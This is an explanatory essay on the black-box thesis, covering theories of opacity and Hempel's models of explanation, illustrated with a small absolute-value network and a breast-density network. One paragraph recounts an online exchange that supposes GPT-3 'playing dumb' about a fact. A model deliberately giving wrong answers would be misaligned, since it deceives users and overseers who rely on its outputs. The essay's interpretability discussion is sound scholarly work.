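# Are neural networks unexplainable? The black-box thesis and theories of scientific explanation

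## What is claimed when a neural network is called a black box?

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units, each of which does a small calculation and passes on the result. Programmers choose the network's layout but do not write the rule it follows. Instead, an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Neural networks now read mammograms, play Go and generate text for chatbots.

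In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot. Neural networks are often called black boxes, and some writers conclude from this that they are unexplainable, a claim known as the black-box thesis. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks are explainable however complex they become. People who repeat the thesis mean different things by it, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

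### A network with two hidden units

Take a network that receives one number, x, and returns one number, y. Between input and output sit two units, which researchers call hidden because they belong to neither end. Every connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects the next. The weight from the input to the first hidden unit is 1, and the weight to the second is −1. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its weight and then applies an activation function, in this case ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The number that results is the unit's activation for that input. The output unit multiplies both activations by a weight of 1 and adds them:

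y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When x = −3, the first hidden unit computes 1 × (−3) = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The second computes (−1) × (−3) = 3, which ReLU leaves at 3. The output is 0 + 3 = 3. For x = 5, the activations are 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones, so the network returns the absolute value of x, its distance from zero. Elhage and colleagues (2022), who study the insides of networks, used the same function as a test case in *Toy Models of Superposition* because ReLU units can compute it simply.

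A person can choose these four weights by hand, but usually training has to find them. Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers, and measures the network's error with a loss function, such as the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Suppose the weight into the second hidden unit starts at −0.5 while the other three weights are already correct. For x = −3 the network returns 1.5 instead of 3, a squared error of 2.25. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how steeply the error rises or falls as each weight changes, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Here the slope is 9. With a step size of 0.05 and the outgoing weights held fixed, the weight moves from −0.5 to −0.95, the output rises to 2.85 and the squared error falls to 0.0225.

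Training a large network means repeating this for millions or billions of weights at once, without anyone needing to know what a particular weight is for.

### Secret boxes and open ones

The 2018 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that is proprietary, and so hidden by its owner. A function of the first kind remains opaque even when all its parameters are visible.

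Secrecy is the simpler case. If a company let customers only enter numbers into the absolute-value network and read the results, the network would be a black box to them, and the company could change that by publishing the four weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, the networks behind chatbots. A closed model takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, a description of its architecture and the code to run it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls the effect of secrecy "shallow opacity", as when a bank rejects a credit card application and tells the applicant only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons.

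Developers can remove almost all secrecy about a neural network, but it may still be a black box. *OPEN-1B* (2026) set out to release a language model's weights, training data, training recipe and evaluations, plus a tool with which anyone can repeat a single training step and check that the result matches the published run bit for bit. Yet according to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a paper on the security of fully transparent language models, it is currently infeasible to clearly link a model's data and weights to its future behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made the same point earlier about networks that recognise images or play Go. They could inspect every weight and compute any internal quantity, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how the processing worked. McNeill (2022), in *Interpreting opacity*,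 finds it puzzling that "We know everything that goes on within artificial neural networks", yet their designers call them inexplicable.

Only the darkness that survives full disclosure concerns the black-box thesis. The usual word for it is opacity: the condition of a system whose working people cannot follow, even if they can inspect every part. (Usage varies. When Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that the obstacle to a theory is complexity and not opacity, they mean by opacity that something is hidden.)

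The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity, with computer simulations in mind. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to the agent if and only if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and partly on who is asking. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a certain step to see that the theorem holds, while another finds it too trivial to count.

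Under this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The absolute-value network is opaque to a person who has not yet seen its weights and stops being so once that person has worked through the sums. By contrast, Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can at present survey the steps behind a chatbot's output in real time. The definition also counts a process as opaque to anyone who does not know *all* the relevant elements. Such a person might still be able to explain something about the process, so opacity in Humphreys's sense does not by itself make a process unexplainable.

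Humphreys later applied the idea to neural networks under the name "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) identifies two parts of this opacity: people do not know the relevant details of how training updated the network, and what the network represents internally may not match any familiar concept in language. In 2017, Alvarado and Humphreys had already asked whether some of those representations are permanently unknowable.

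### Three strengths of the thesis

The weakest version of the thesis is that nobody has yet explained large networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known complaint of this kind in *AGI Ruin*: "We've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices". The matrices are the tables of numbers that hold a network's weights. Yudkowsky also suggests that whatever lies behind the numbers is probably too alien to translate into human thinking, which sounds like a stronger claim. But Yudkowsky writes at the start of the essay that none of the difficulties it describes would be impossible for human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The weakest version is also the one that new research can overturn from one month to the next.

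A stronger version holds that the limits of the human mind will always prevent us from explaining such networks, though some other mind might be able to. Lillicrap and Kording raise, without endorsing, the possibility that no human can ever understand a network trained on a complex task but some superhuman AI could. Humphreys's essential opacity has the same form when the agent is a human being. So does what Müller calls "deep opacity", which even experts cannot remove with their best efforts.

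The strongest version of the thesis is that no explanation exists, regardless of what humans can understand. Yampolskiy (2019) comes close to this in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claiming that some decisions of superintelligent systems "will never be explainable, even in principle". The claim does not cover every decision or every system, and a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe counts as explainable. Yampolskiy also defines unexplainability as the impossibility of an explanation that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible, so an accurate explanation that nobody could comprehend would not count against the claim.

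Páez reaches a similar verdict from the requirement that everything in an explanation be true, which philosophers call factivity. As Knoks and Raleigh report in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Páez argues that the simplified models researchers use to account for a network's outputs are only coarse approximations of it, so they are bound to be false in places. Páez concludes that explanations of black-box systems in the traditional sense are impossible in principle. Páez still thinks that people can gain a kind of understanding of a network from these models, and so allows understanding without explanation, whereas Yampolskiy makes comprehension a condition of explanation.

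The claims "human beings never could" and "no explanation exists" are equivalent if something only counts as an explanation when some human being can understand it. But if an explanation can exist that nobody understands, a person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Erasmus and colleagues hold that such explanations can exist, and much of their dispute with Páez depends on this view.

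### What is there to explain?

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and what explains it the explanans. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. The movement is the explanandum. The explanans consists of the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody has brought a magnet close, and the movement is deduced from these. Stating all this in words, formulas or diagrams produces an explanatory text, which is distinct from the magnet and the bearing themselves.

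With a neural network, people who ask for an explanation may have any of at least four explananda in mind:

- why the network gave this output for this input;
- what function it computes over all its inputs, and how its parts do so;
- why training produced these weights and not others;
- why training of this kind works at all.

(Explaining the world by means of a network, for instance learning from it what makes a mole malignant, is a separate undertaking, and Knoks and Raleigh warn that the literature often runs the two together.)

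An explanation of one output of the absolute-value network is short. Given x = −3, the second hidden unit contributes 3 and the first contributes nothing. This does not explain the output for x = 5, where the second unit contributes nothing. An explanation of the whole function has to cover every input, which takes two cases here and might take any number in a large network. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) treats explaining a model and explaining a single outcome as different problems. It finds that one research community mostly tries to describe how black boxes work, while another tries to explain particular decisions even where it does not understand the system in general.

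The question of why training produced a particular network is about the network's history. Suppose the small network's two incoming weights start at 0.4 and 0.2, both outgoing weights start at 1, and gradient descent trains it in small steps on the absolute values of various numbers. Every negative input leaves both hidden units at 0, and a slight change to any weight doesn't alter that output, so the negative examples contribute nothing to the gradient. The positive examples push the weights up until the network gets them right. Training then stops at a network that is correct for every positive number and returns 0 for every negative one. If one incoming weight had started below zero, as in the earlier example, training could have found the absolute value. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a similar failure occurs with a single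 ReLU unit and two training examples. From certain starting weights, gradient descent stays permanently at a solution that gets one of the two examples wrong.

When a network fails to learn its task, its final weights are enough to determine what it computes and how, but not why it failed. Explaining the failure also requires its initial weights, which the finished network does not show. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what patterns a trained network has encoded, from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how its weights evolved during training. Learning opacity can persist even for designers who have full access to the training process. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted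 its training examples.

Mathematicians can explain why training works in some simple cases. For piecewise linear functions, such as the absolute value, whose graphs consist of straight segments, *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method* (2021) establishes that the probability of the error shrinking to zero approaches 1 as the number of hidden units and the number of random restarts grow, provided that the steps are small enough. Large networks lack a comparable account. Simon and colleagues write that no unified scientific framework yet explains why or how these networks learn so well, although "nothing about the learning process is hidden", and they expect a theory to come.

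Three strengths and four explananda make twelve possible claims, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They understand this code, including the training rule, and teach it to students, but they do not understand the trained network's millions of weights.

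An online exchange about Yudkowsky's complaint shows how easily people talk past each other about whether networks are opaque. The post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* answers Yudkowsky with a mathematical theory by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of tracking each atom. Similarly, the theory describes the statistics of all the networks that training might produce from different random starting weights. It yields testable predictions, for example about the best ratio of a network's depth to its width. One commenter imagined GPT-3, an early large language model, stating that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, and asked whether anyone could tell from the weights if it was playing dumb or had the fact wrong. The commenter could not see how the theory would help, and guessed that Yudkowsky had meant questions like this, about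 what one particular network is doing, while the post was about why deep learning works. The post's author conceded that this might be right.

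## Which properties of a network make it hard to explain?

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it returns a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its parameters (the weights and any other numbers that training sets). Doctors can likewise justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

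### Adding one property at a time

Various writers have blamed opacity on five properties that most networks share, and Søgaard asks which of them would be enough to cause it. Søgaard starts with a small model that people generally consider transparent, adds one property and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from an opaque network would be a poor test, because the network might stay opaque for another reason even if that property is enough to cause opacity.

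One such model is the decision tree, a nested series of if-else questions that an algorithm derives from data. A tree in Søgaard's paper sorts objects by colour and shape, putting red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1 and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. Another is the Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs in each class and multiplies the frequencies as if the features were independent. Suppose half of all objects belong to class 1, and boxes make up 90 per cent of class 1 but 50 per cent of class 0. For a new box, the classifier compares 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and assigns it to class 1. When these models are small, a person can work through both their training and their predictions by hand.

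Søgaard finds that only size is sufficient for inference-opacity and only incremental training is sufficient for training-opacity:

| Property | Meaning | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It computes with quantities that vary smoothly instead of a few symbols | No | No |
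| Nonlinearity | Its output does not change in proportion to its input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its inner parameters have no fixed meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training adjusts it on one small batch of examples after another | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

**Size** makes a network hard to explain because nobody can keep billions of parameters in mind while following a calculation. Søgaard argues that a decision tree or a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters would be opaque for the same reason. Many researchers would disagree about Naive Bayes, because its parameters do not interact and an expert could go through them one by one to find those that decide the answer. Søgaard replies that often no small group of them decides it. A person can see that eight positive words outweigh four negative ones in a 100-word film review, but as reviews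 get longer, the words that matter soon exceed anyone's short-term memory. Size does not hide where the parameters of a Naive Bayes classifier came from, however, because each is still a simple statistic, such as how often the word "good" occurs in favourable reviews.

**Continuity.** People may reason more easily with symbols than with continuous quantities, but continuity alone doesn't make a model opaque. A small Naive Bayes classifier works with probabilities and is transparent in both senses.

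**Nonlinearity.** Small decision trees are nonlinear, yet both their answers and their training are easy to follow. Søgaard compares ReLU to a simple tax system with a threshold, and then chains two such rules. The first replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30. The second takes the result and, if it is above 15, multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. Otherwise, each rule leaves its input unchanged. Together they return x when x is at most 15, 4x + 3 when x is above 15 and at most 30, and 12x + 19 when x is above 30. Most readers could not follow a much longer chain, but Søgaard attributes that to its length, and so to size.

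A network's hidden units are **instrumental**, meaning that nobody decides in advance what they will stand for. Søgaard likens them to compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density. A small decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to follow than one that splits on volume. A unit that combines hundreds of inputs is hard to grasp, but Søgaard again attributes this to the number of inputs. Parameters without fixed meanings do not make training opaque either, unless the training is also incremental.

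**Incrementality.** Training history makes no difference to inference-opacity. One network's random starting weights could, by a tiny chance, be exactly those that another network reached after long training, and the two networks would then be equally easy or hard to follow.

The history does matter for training-opacity, because the order of the examples can affect the result. Suppose a model with one weight, y = wx, starts at w = 0, and each training step moves the weight halfway towards the value that fits the example. The model is trained on two measurements at x = 1, one with y = 1 and the other with y = 3. If the 1 comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If the 3 comes first, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. By contrast, the average of the two measurements is 2 in either order. Søgaard points out that even a network with two parameters may have been trained on millions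 of examples in a random order that nobody stored. Some incremental methods avoid the problem. For example, ID5R, which builds decision trees, produces the same tree whatever the order.

### Other ways to divide opacity

Søgaard considers only algorithms, but Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, looks at the whole computer system and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. A system can have one of these without the others. Climate modellers, for instance, often add local fixes without theoretical motivation, so the program may not carry out the algorithm it appears to follow. In machine learning, Creel counts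 knowledge of both the learning algorithm and the learned algorithm as functional transparency, so both of Søgaard's opacities are failures of functional transparency.

Boge (2022) separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Philosophers of science still use this distinction, for example in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). The distinction resembles Søgaard's pair, but Boge's "what" mainly concerns the patterns in the data that a network exploits. In one of Boge's examples, particle physicists studied a network that picked out signs of a new particle. They removed the information about one physical quantity, such as the particle's mass, from the data and measured how much worse the network did. They could then tell which quantities the network relied on without studying how its weights had changed during training.

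Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, instead distinguishes a model's inner workings from its relation to the phenomenon it models. Søgaard deals only with the inner workings. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025), by Raleigh and Knoks, cites all four philosophers alongside experiments on networks' inner workings, such as a study of how the language model GPT-2 determines which of two numbers is greater.

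### Does size cause opacity by itself?

People can understand why the candidate with the most votes won a national election without keeping every vote in mind. A Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is similar, because each word adds evidence to one side or the other and no word changes the effect of another. An expert can therefore explain why, in general, the classifier calls a review favourable, and can rank the words that contributed most to a particular verdict. That seems to meet Søgaard's definition of transparency, even if the full list is too long to remember.

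A large network can be transparent too. If a network has ten inputs, one output, about a million weights and no activation functions, each layer only multiplies and adds. An expert can therefore multiply the layers' weight matrices together to get ten numbers, one for each input, that reproduce the network's output exactly.

With ReLU units the layers no longer collapse like this, and even a small network can divide its inputs into a huge number of cases. Suppose each layer subtracts a constant from the number it receives and takes the absolute value, which requires two ReLU units. If the constant halves from each layer to the next, every layer doubles the number of straight segments in the network's graph. Twenty layers have 40 hidden units and 80 weights, but the graph has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 segments. Neither the million-weight network without ReLU nor Søgaard's chain of two rules is hard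 to explain, so size and nonlinearity may make a network hard to explain only when combined. A test that adds one property at a time to a small model would miss such a combined effect.

Søgaard anticipates the objection that the properties cause opacity in combination, and replies that not every network has all five. Some leave out nonlinear activation functions, and others use weights with only two possible values. But a combination of two properties could cause opacity without the other three. Søgaard also reports finding no inference-opaque small model in the literature, and proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. The lack of examples is better evidence, but it suggests that size is necessary for opacity, not that it is sufficient. Søgaard admits to having no proof that size is the only sufficient source, and grants in a footnote that depth makes a network more complex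 by adding interactions.

The folding network can be described in one sentence, "each layer folds the graph again", so it is not a clear counterexample to the hypothesis. A trained network with equally few weights but no such pattern might be one. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, argues that opacity in Humphreys's sense, ignorance of the relevant elements of a process, is only part of what people complain about. Another part is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. On this view, a network with many parameters could become much less opaque without losing any of them, if somebody found the right description. We cannot tell from a network's parameter count whether such a description exists, but *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) gives some reason for hope, since training often steers even complex networks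 towards simple representations.

Whether a network is opaque under Søgaard's definitions depends on what "upon inspection" means. The million-weight network without activation functions looks impossible to understand to someone who only reads its weights, but it becomes transparent after some routine multiplication. Creel makes a similar point against Humphreys, who had described some processes as opaque because they run too fast for people to follow. A modern computer does even a simple sum too fast to follow, but a person can examine the sum afterwards and understand it. If inspection means only reading the weights, it takes very little to make a network opaque, and its opacity is weak evidence that no one could explain it with more work. If inspection includes years of calculation and experiment, Søgaard's argument from short-term memory is not enough to show that a network is opaque,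 because researchers can write things down, divide the work and look for patterns.

The argument that incremental training makes networks hard to explain has a different weakness. The one-weight model above learned incrementally, yet two lines of arithmetic explain its final weight. Søgaard's two-parameter network has a much longer training history and no record of its order. Developers can keep a record, and the length of the history is again a matter of size. A network with a million weights that trains on a million batches may undergo a trillion changes to single weights. But Søgaard rejected nonlinearity and instrumentality as sources of the difficulty because only large cases of them were hard to follow, and incrementality should fail by the same standard.

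Stein and Raidl offer a better reason why training is hard to explain. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, much as a ball placed on the ridge of a roof could roll down either side. Training also involves feedback, since each change to the weights affects the next, and it is sensitive to the data. A replay of one training run shows only what happened from one starting point, but people who ask why training went as it did often want to know what would have happened from a slightly different one. Stein and Raidl add that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

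### Opacity by degrees

If inference-opacity comes mainly from size, whether or not nonlinearity also contributes, then no particular number of parameters marks the point where a transparent model becomes a black box. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) likewise treats opacity as a matter of degree, and describes deep networks as objectively more opaque than hand-coded rules.

Making a network smaller helps only up to a point. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 weights out of a million. Søgaard compares further simplification to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full page does. In mathematical terms, the task is to find a smaller model that minimises

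D + λS

where D measures how far the smaller model's outputs differ from the network's, S is the number of its nonzero parameters, and λ says how much brevity is worth. Raising λ favours a model that is easier to take in but less faithful to the original.

This kind of opacity is not unique to neural networks either. Boge claims that opacity about what has been learned is unique to them, but Søgaard lists other algorithms that are also large, instrumental and incremental, such as the online random forest, a collection of decision trees that grows as data arrive. Søgaard also discusses Zerilli (2022), who holds that a large linear model can be inspected step by step even when nobody can take it in all at once, whereas a deep network cannot be inspected even step by step. Søgaard replies that people can generally translate networks into decision trees, whose steps are no more complicated. But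 the translation may be very long. A decision tree for the folding network, with one branch for each straight segment, would need more than a million branches and would make the network's simple pattern harder to see.

Humans may be even more opaque than networks. In one of Søgaard's examples, a doctor called Mary has by chance seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses it in another patient with bushy eyebrows, nobody, including Mary, can be sure whether the eyebrows influenced her decision. Anyone who has a network's weights can at least print out every step of its calculation. Søgaard says that accounts of the brain in terms of billions of neurons "are explanations but not useful explanations". If the same is true of accounts in terms of a network's weights, the network's size limits what people can do with an explanation but does not show that none exists.

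## Is a complete list of the weights an explanation?

Whether a printout of every weight explains a network's output depends on what an explanation is. In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers of science held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the circumstances in which it happened. Anyone who has a network's weights and its input can derive its output, so on this view the printout looks like an explanation, however long it is. Erasmus and colleagues accept that conclusion. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects it. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

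### Explanation as derivation

When somebody plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim 1948) explains why. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands, which gives the mercury more room, and its level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the level rises. Some premises of this explanation describe the circumstances, such as the thermometer being a glass tube partly filled with mercury. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will fall and then rise.

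Philosophers call this a deductive-nomological (DN) explanation, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". Its general form is:

L₁, L₂, … (general laws)
C₁, C₂, … (particular conditions)
Therefore E (the event to be explained)

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The statement to be explained must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need the laws, and it must be possible in principle to test the premises by observation or experiment. The premises must also be true, a requirement called factivity. They considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the premises, but rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation for a century and stop being one when new evidence turned up. People would normally say that it had never been correct.

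Many laws give only probabilities, so Hempel later added the inductive-statistical (IS) model to cover them. Suppose 90 per cent of people with a streptococcus infection recover quickly if they take penicillin, and Jones took it and did. These premises do not entail that Jones would recover quickly, but they make it very likely, and for Hempel that is enough to explain it. If only 30 per cent of patients recovered quickly, penicillin would not explain Jones's recovery under this model. In both models, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected.

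The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes two counterexamples that persuaded many philosophers that this is not enough. In the first, a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 10 metres long. This derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But we can also use the same law to derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, and the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

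In the other counterexample, a witch touches some table salt with a wand and somebody puts the salt in water. The proposed explanation is that all salt hexed this way dissolves in water and this salt was hexed, so it dissolves. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the hex had nothing to do with it. A common diagnosis is that an explanation has to cite causes. Páez remarks that philosophers now regard both of Hempel's models as of only historical interest, but sets this aside to argue with Erasmus and colleagues on their own terms.

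### Does complexity ever defeat a derivation?

Erasmus and colleagues defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable. Suppose a phenomenon E follows from a law L and some conditions. If we replace L with several more detailed laws that together entail it, E still follows from laws. In their example of a steel bearing that moves towards a magnet, a physicist could add the initial distance of the magnet, the friction of the table, the laws of motion and a formula for the magnetic force. Fewer people could follow the result, but it would still be a deduction. Since a deduction can be valid at any length, they conclude that complexity threatens only our understanding of an explanation. They make the same argument about explanations that cite causes or mechanisms. Prasetya replies that the argument fails if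 explanations also have to unify different phenomena.

The argument is hard to fault for DN explanations, provided that the added premises are true and the derivation uses them. It works less well for IS explanations. Erasmus and colleagues say that a new statistical premise may change the probability of the event but not the kind of inference. But if Jones's doctors discover that the infection was a penicillin-resistant strain, from which only 10 per cent of patients recover quickly, his quick recovery becomes improbable, and by Hempel's standard the premises no longer explain it. Erasmus and colleagues would call this a less successful explanation. Yet when they introduce the IS model, they accept that a gene mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if it did not make the cancer probable enough. So extra information can defeat an IS explanation by making the event improbable, though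 not by making the explanation more complicated. This problem does not affect a network with fixed weights, because its output follows from its input with certainty.

### A network that grades mammograms

Erasmus and colleagues apply Hempel's models to a network that assesses the density of breast tissue. Dense tissue raises the risk of breast cancer and can hide tumours on a mammogram, so radiologists sort mammograms into four grades, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. A team from Massachusetts General Hospital and MIT, led by the radiologist Constance Lehman, built a network to do the same and described it in *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning* (2019). They trained it on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women, using radiologists' original grades, and tested it on 8,677 other mammograms. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images.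 In 17 of its 18 layers, it applies small grids of weights to one patch of the image after another. The last layer turns the results into a score for each grade.

The network agreed with the radiologists in the following percentages of cases:

| | All four grades | Dense or not dense |
|---|---|---|
| Test mammograms | 77% | 87% |
| Clinical use | 90% | 94% |

The clinical figures may be higher partly because the radiologists could see the network's answer. According to RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*, they accepted its assessment of 10,149 out of 10,763 mammograms, or 94 per cent. A radiologist who was undecided between two grades may have accepted the network's. *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk* reports agreement on four grades, corrected for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better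 than guessing. Agreement was 0.67 on the test mammograms and 0.85 in the clinic. In a separate trial, it was 0.78 against the grades that five radiologists had agreed on for 500 mammograms.

Suppose the network grades a certain mammogram as extremely dense. To explain this, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight and connection, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that an image goes into the grade with the highest score. The grade follows by calculation. (They also include the network's output value among the premises. This is a slip, because a derivation that assumes the output does not explain it, but the other premises are sufficient without it.)

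Erasmus and colleagues instead use the IS model to explain the network's accuracy, citing its training procedure and training data. Páez objects that Hempel meant the model for individual events, and that they never say how details of training could amount to statistical laws. Citing the network's accuracy as the law doesn't help either. If we know that the network agrees with radiologists 87 per cent of the time, we can expect it to agree with them about the next mammogram, but we don't learn how it will arrive at the grade. The case for explainability therefore depends on the DN model.

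A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, too many for anyone to write out the derivation by hand. The absolute-value network has four, and the derivation of its output for the input −3 has the same form:

L₁. For every input x, the activation of the first hidden unit is a₁ = ReLU(1 × x).
L₂. For every input x, the activation of the second hidden unit is a₂ = ReLU(−1 × x).
L₃. The output is y = 1 × a₁ + 1 × a₂.
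C. The input is x = −3.

From L₁ and C, a₁ = ReLU(−3) = 0.
From L₂ and C, a₂ = ReLU(3) = 3.
From L₃, y = 0 + 3.
E. The output is 3.

Erasmus and colleagues also use an absolute-value network as an example, but with a single law, y = |x|. That law follows from the other three, since for any x one hidden unit's activation is |x| and the other's is 0. The longer derivation replaces one law with several that jointly entail it, as in their argument for the indefeasibility thesis. For the breast-density network, however, researchers have only the long derivation, because nobody has found a short law that its millions of weights entail and that a derivation could start from instead. This doesn't invalidate the long derivation, but the comparison with the steel bearing is a little flattering, because physicists had the simple law about magnets before the complicated ones.

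The flagpole problem also applies to neural networks. Given that the output is 3 and the input is negative, L₁ to L₃ entail that the input is −3. But the output does not explain the input, which is −3 because somebody typed it in. So, as with the flagpole, a derivation can meet Hempel's requirements without explaining its conclusion. Erasmus and colleagues grant that a theory based on causal dependence could help with such cases.

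### Trivial or false?

Páez argues that Erasmus and colleagues' claim that neural networks are explainable is either trivial or false, depending on what "explanation" means. If an explanation consists of the causes themselves, known or unknown, the claim is true but trivial, because something caused every output of every network. If an explanation is an explanatory text, meaning a true description of those causes, Páez thinks the claim is false, because people cannot always supply one.

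Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading, writing that if networks were explainable merely because they exist, this would have no bearing on what people want when they call for explainable AI. Both sides therefore agree that the question is about explanatory texts, but disagree about whether anyone can write a true one for a large network.

The philosopher Peter Railton described an "ideal explanatory text", which would contain all the causes and laws relevant to an event. The explanations people give convey small parts of it. For most events nobody will ever have the ideal text, but the developers of a neural network have a file that looks very much like one.

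### Can anyone verify the weights?

Páez argues that there is no direct access to a network's hidden layers, so nobody can verify the weights or tell whether an explanatory text that lists them is true. This is right about people who use a network only through a website. But a computer has to read the weights in order to run the network, so whoever runs it has a file that contains them. Anyone who holds that file can read the weights, calculate each hidden unit's activation and check the result against the output that the computer gives. They can also change a weight and see whether the output changes as the calculation predicts. (Computers round their numbers, so a calculation by hand may differ slightly, but this will not alter the grade of a mammogram unless two grades are almost tied.)

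Páez supports the argument with a point about identifiability. A model is identifiable if a large enough set of training examples would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Deep networks usually aren't identifiable, and neither is the absolute-value network. Swapping its two hidden units changes the incoming weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, but every output stays the same. Doubling the first incoming weight and halving the first outgoing one also preserves every output, because 0.5 × ReLU(2x) = ReLU(x). No collection of numbers and their absolute values could show which of these versions produced an answer.

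Networks for the same medical task can differ far more than this. Anant, Hernández López and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning*, trained three designs on the same mammograms. The designs matched the radiologists' grades on conventional digital mammograms 73, 70 and 73 per cent of the time, although the researchers point out that different designs pick up different patterns in an image. A person who knew only the training data and the accuracy could not tell which network had graded a particular mammogram.

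Non-identifiability limits what people can infer about the weights from the data, but the hospital that runs the network can read the weights directly. This limit matters more when the question is why training produced these weights and not others, since the data alone do not settle that.

The factivity requirement would not be violated even if nobody could check the weights, because it demands that the premises be true, and a premise can be true without anyone being able to confirm it. Hempel and Oppenheim were explicit about this for laws, which they required to be true even though they thought evidence could only ever make it probable that a statement is a law.

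### From features to outputs

Páez also objects that no law connects the inputs of a network to its outputs. A bank may train a network on its customers' incomes, ages and credit histories, but Páez sees no guarantee that the same features will always lead to the same prediction. The activation functions also make the network nonlinear, so the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. Páez concludes that no single lawlike statement can express the relationship between inputs and outputs.

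A network with fixed weights returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, unless its developers have deliberately added randomness, so the worry about determinism is misplaced. Páez dismisses the IS model for this reason, writing that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". The outputs may change if the bank trains a new network, but then there is a different network to explain. Results can also vary when researchers repeat LIME, a method that estimates which features mattered by testing random variations of an input. This is a defect in the method, since the network's output for the original input does not change.

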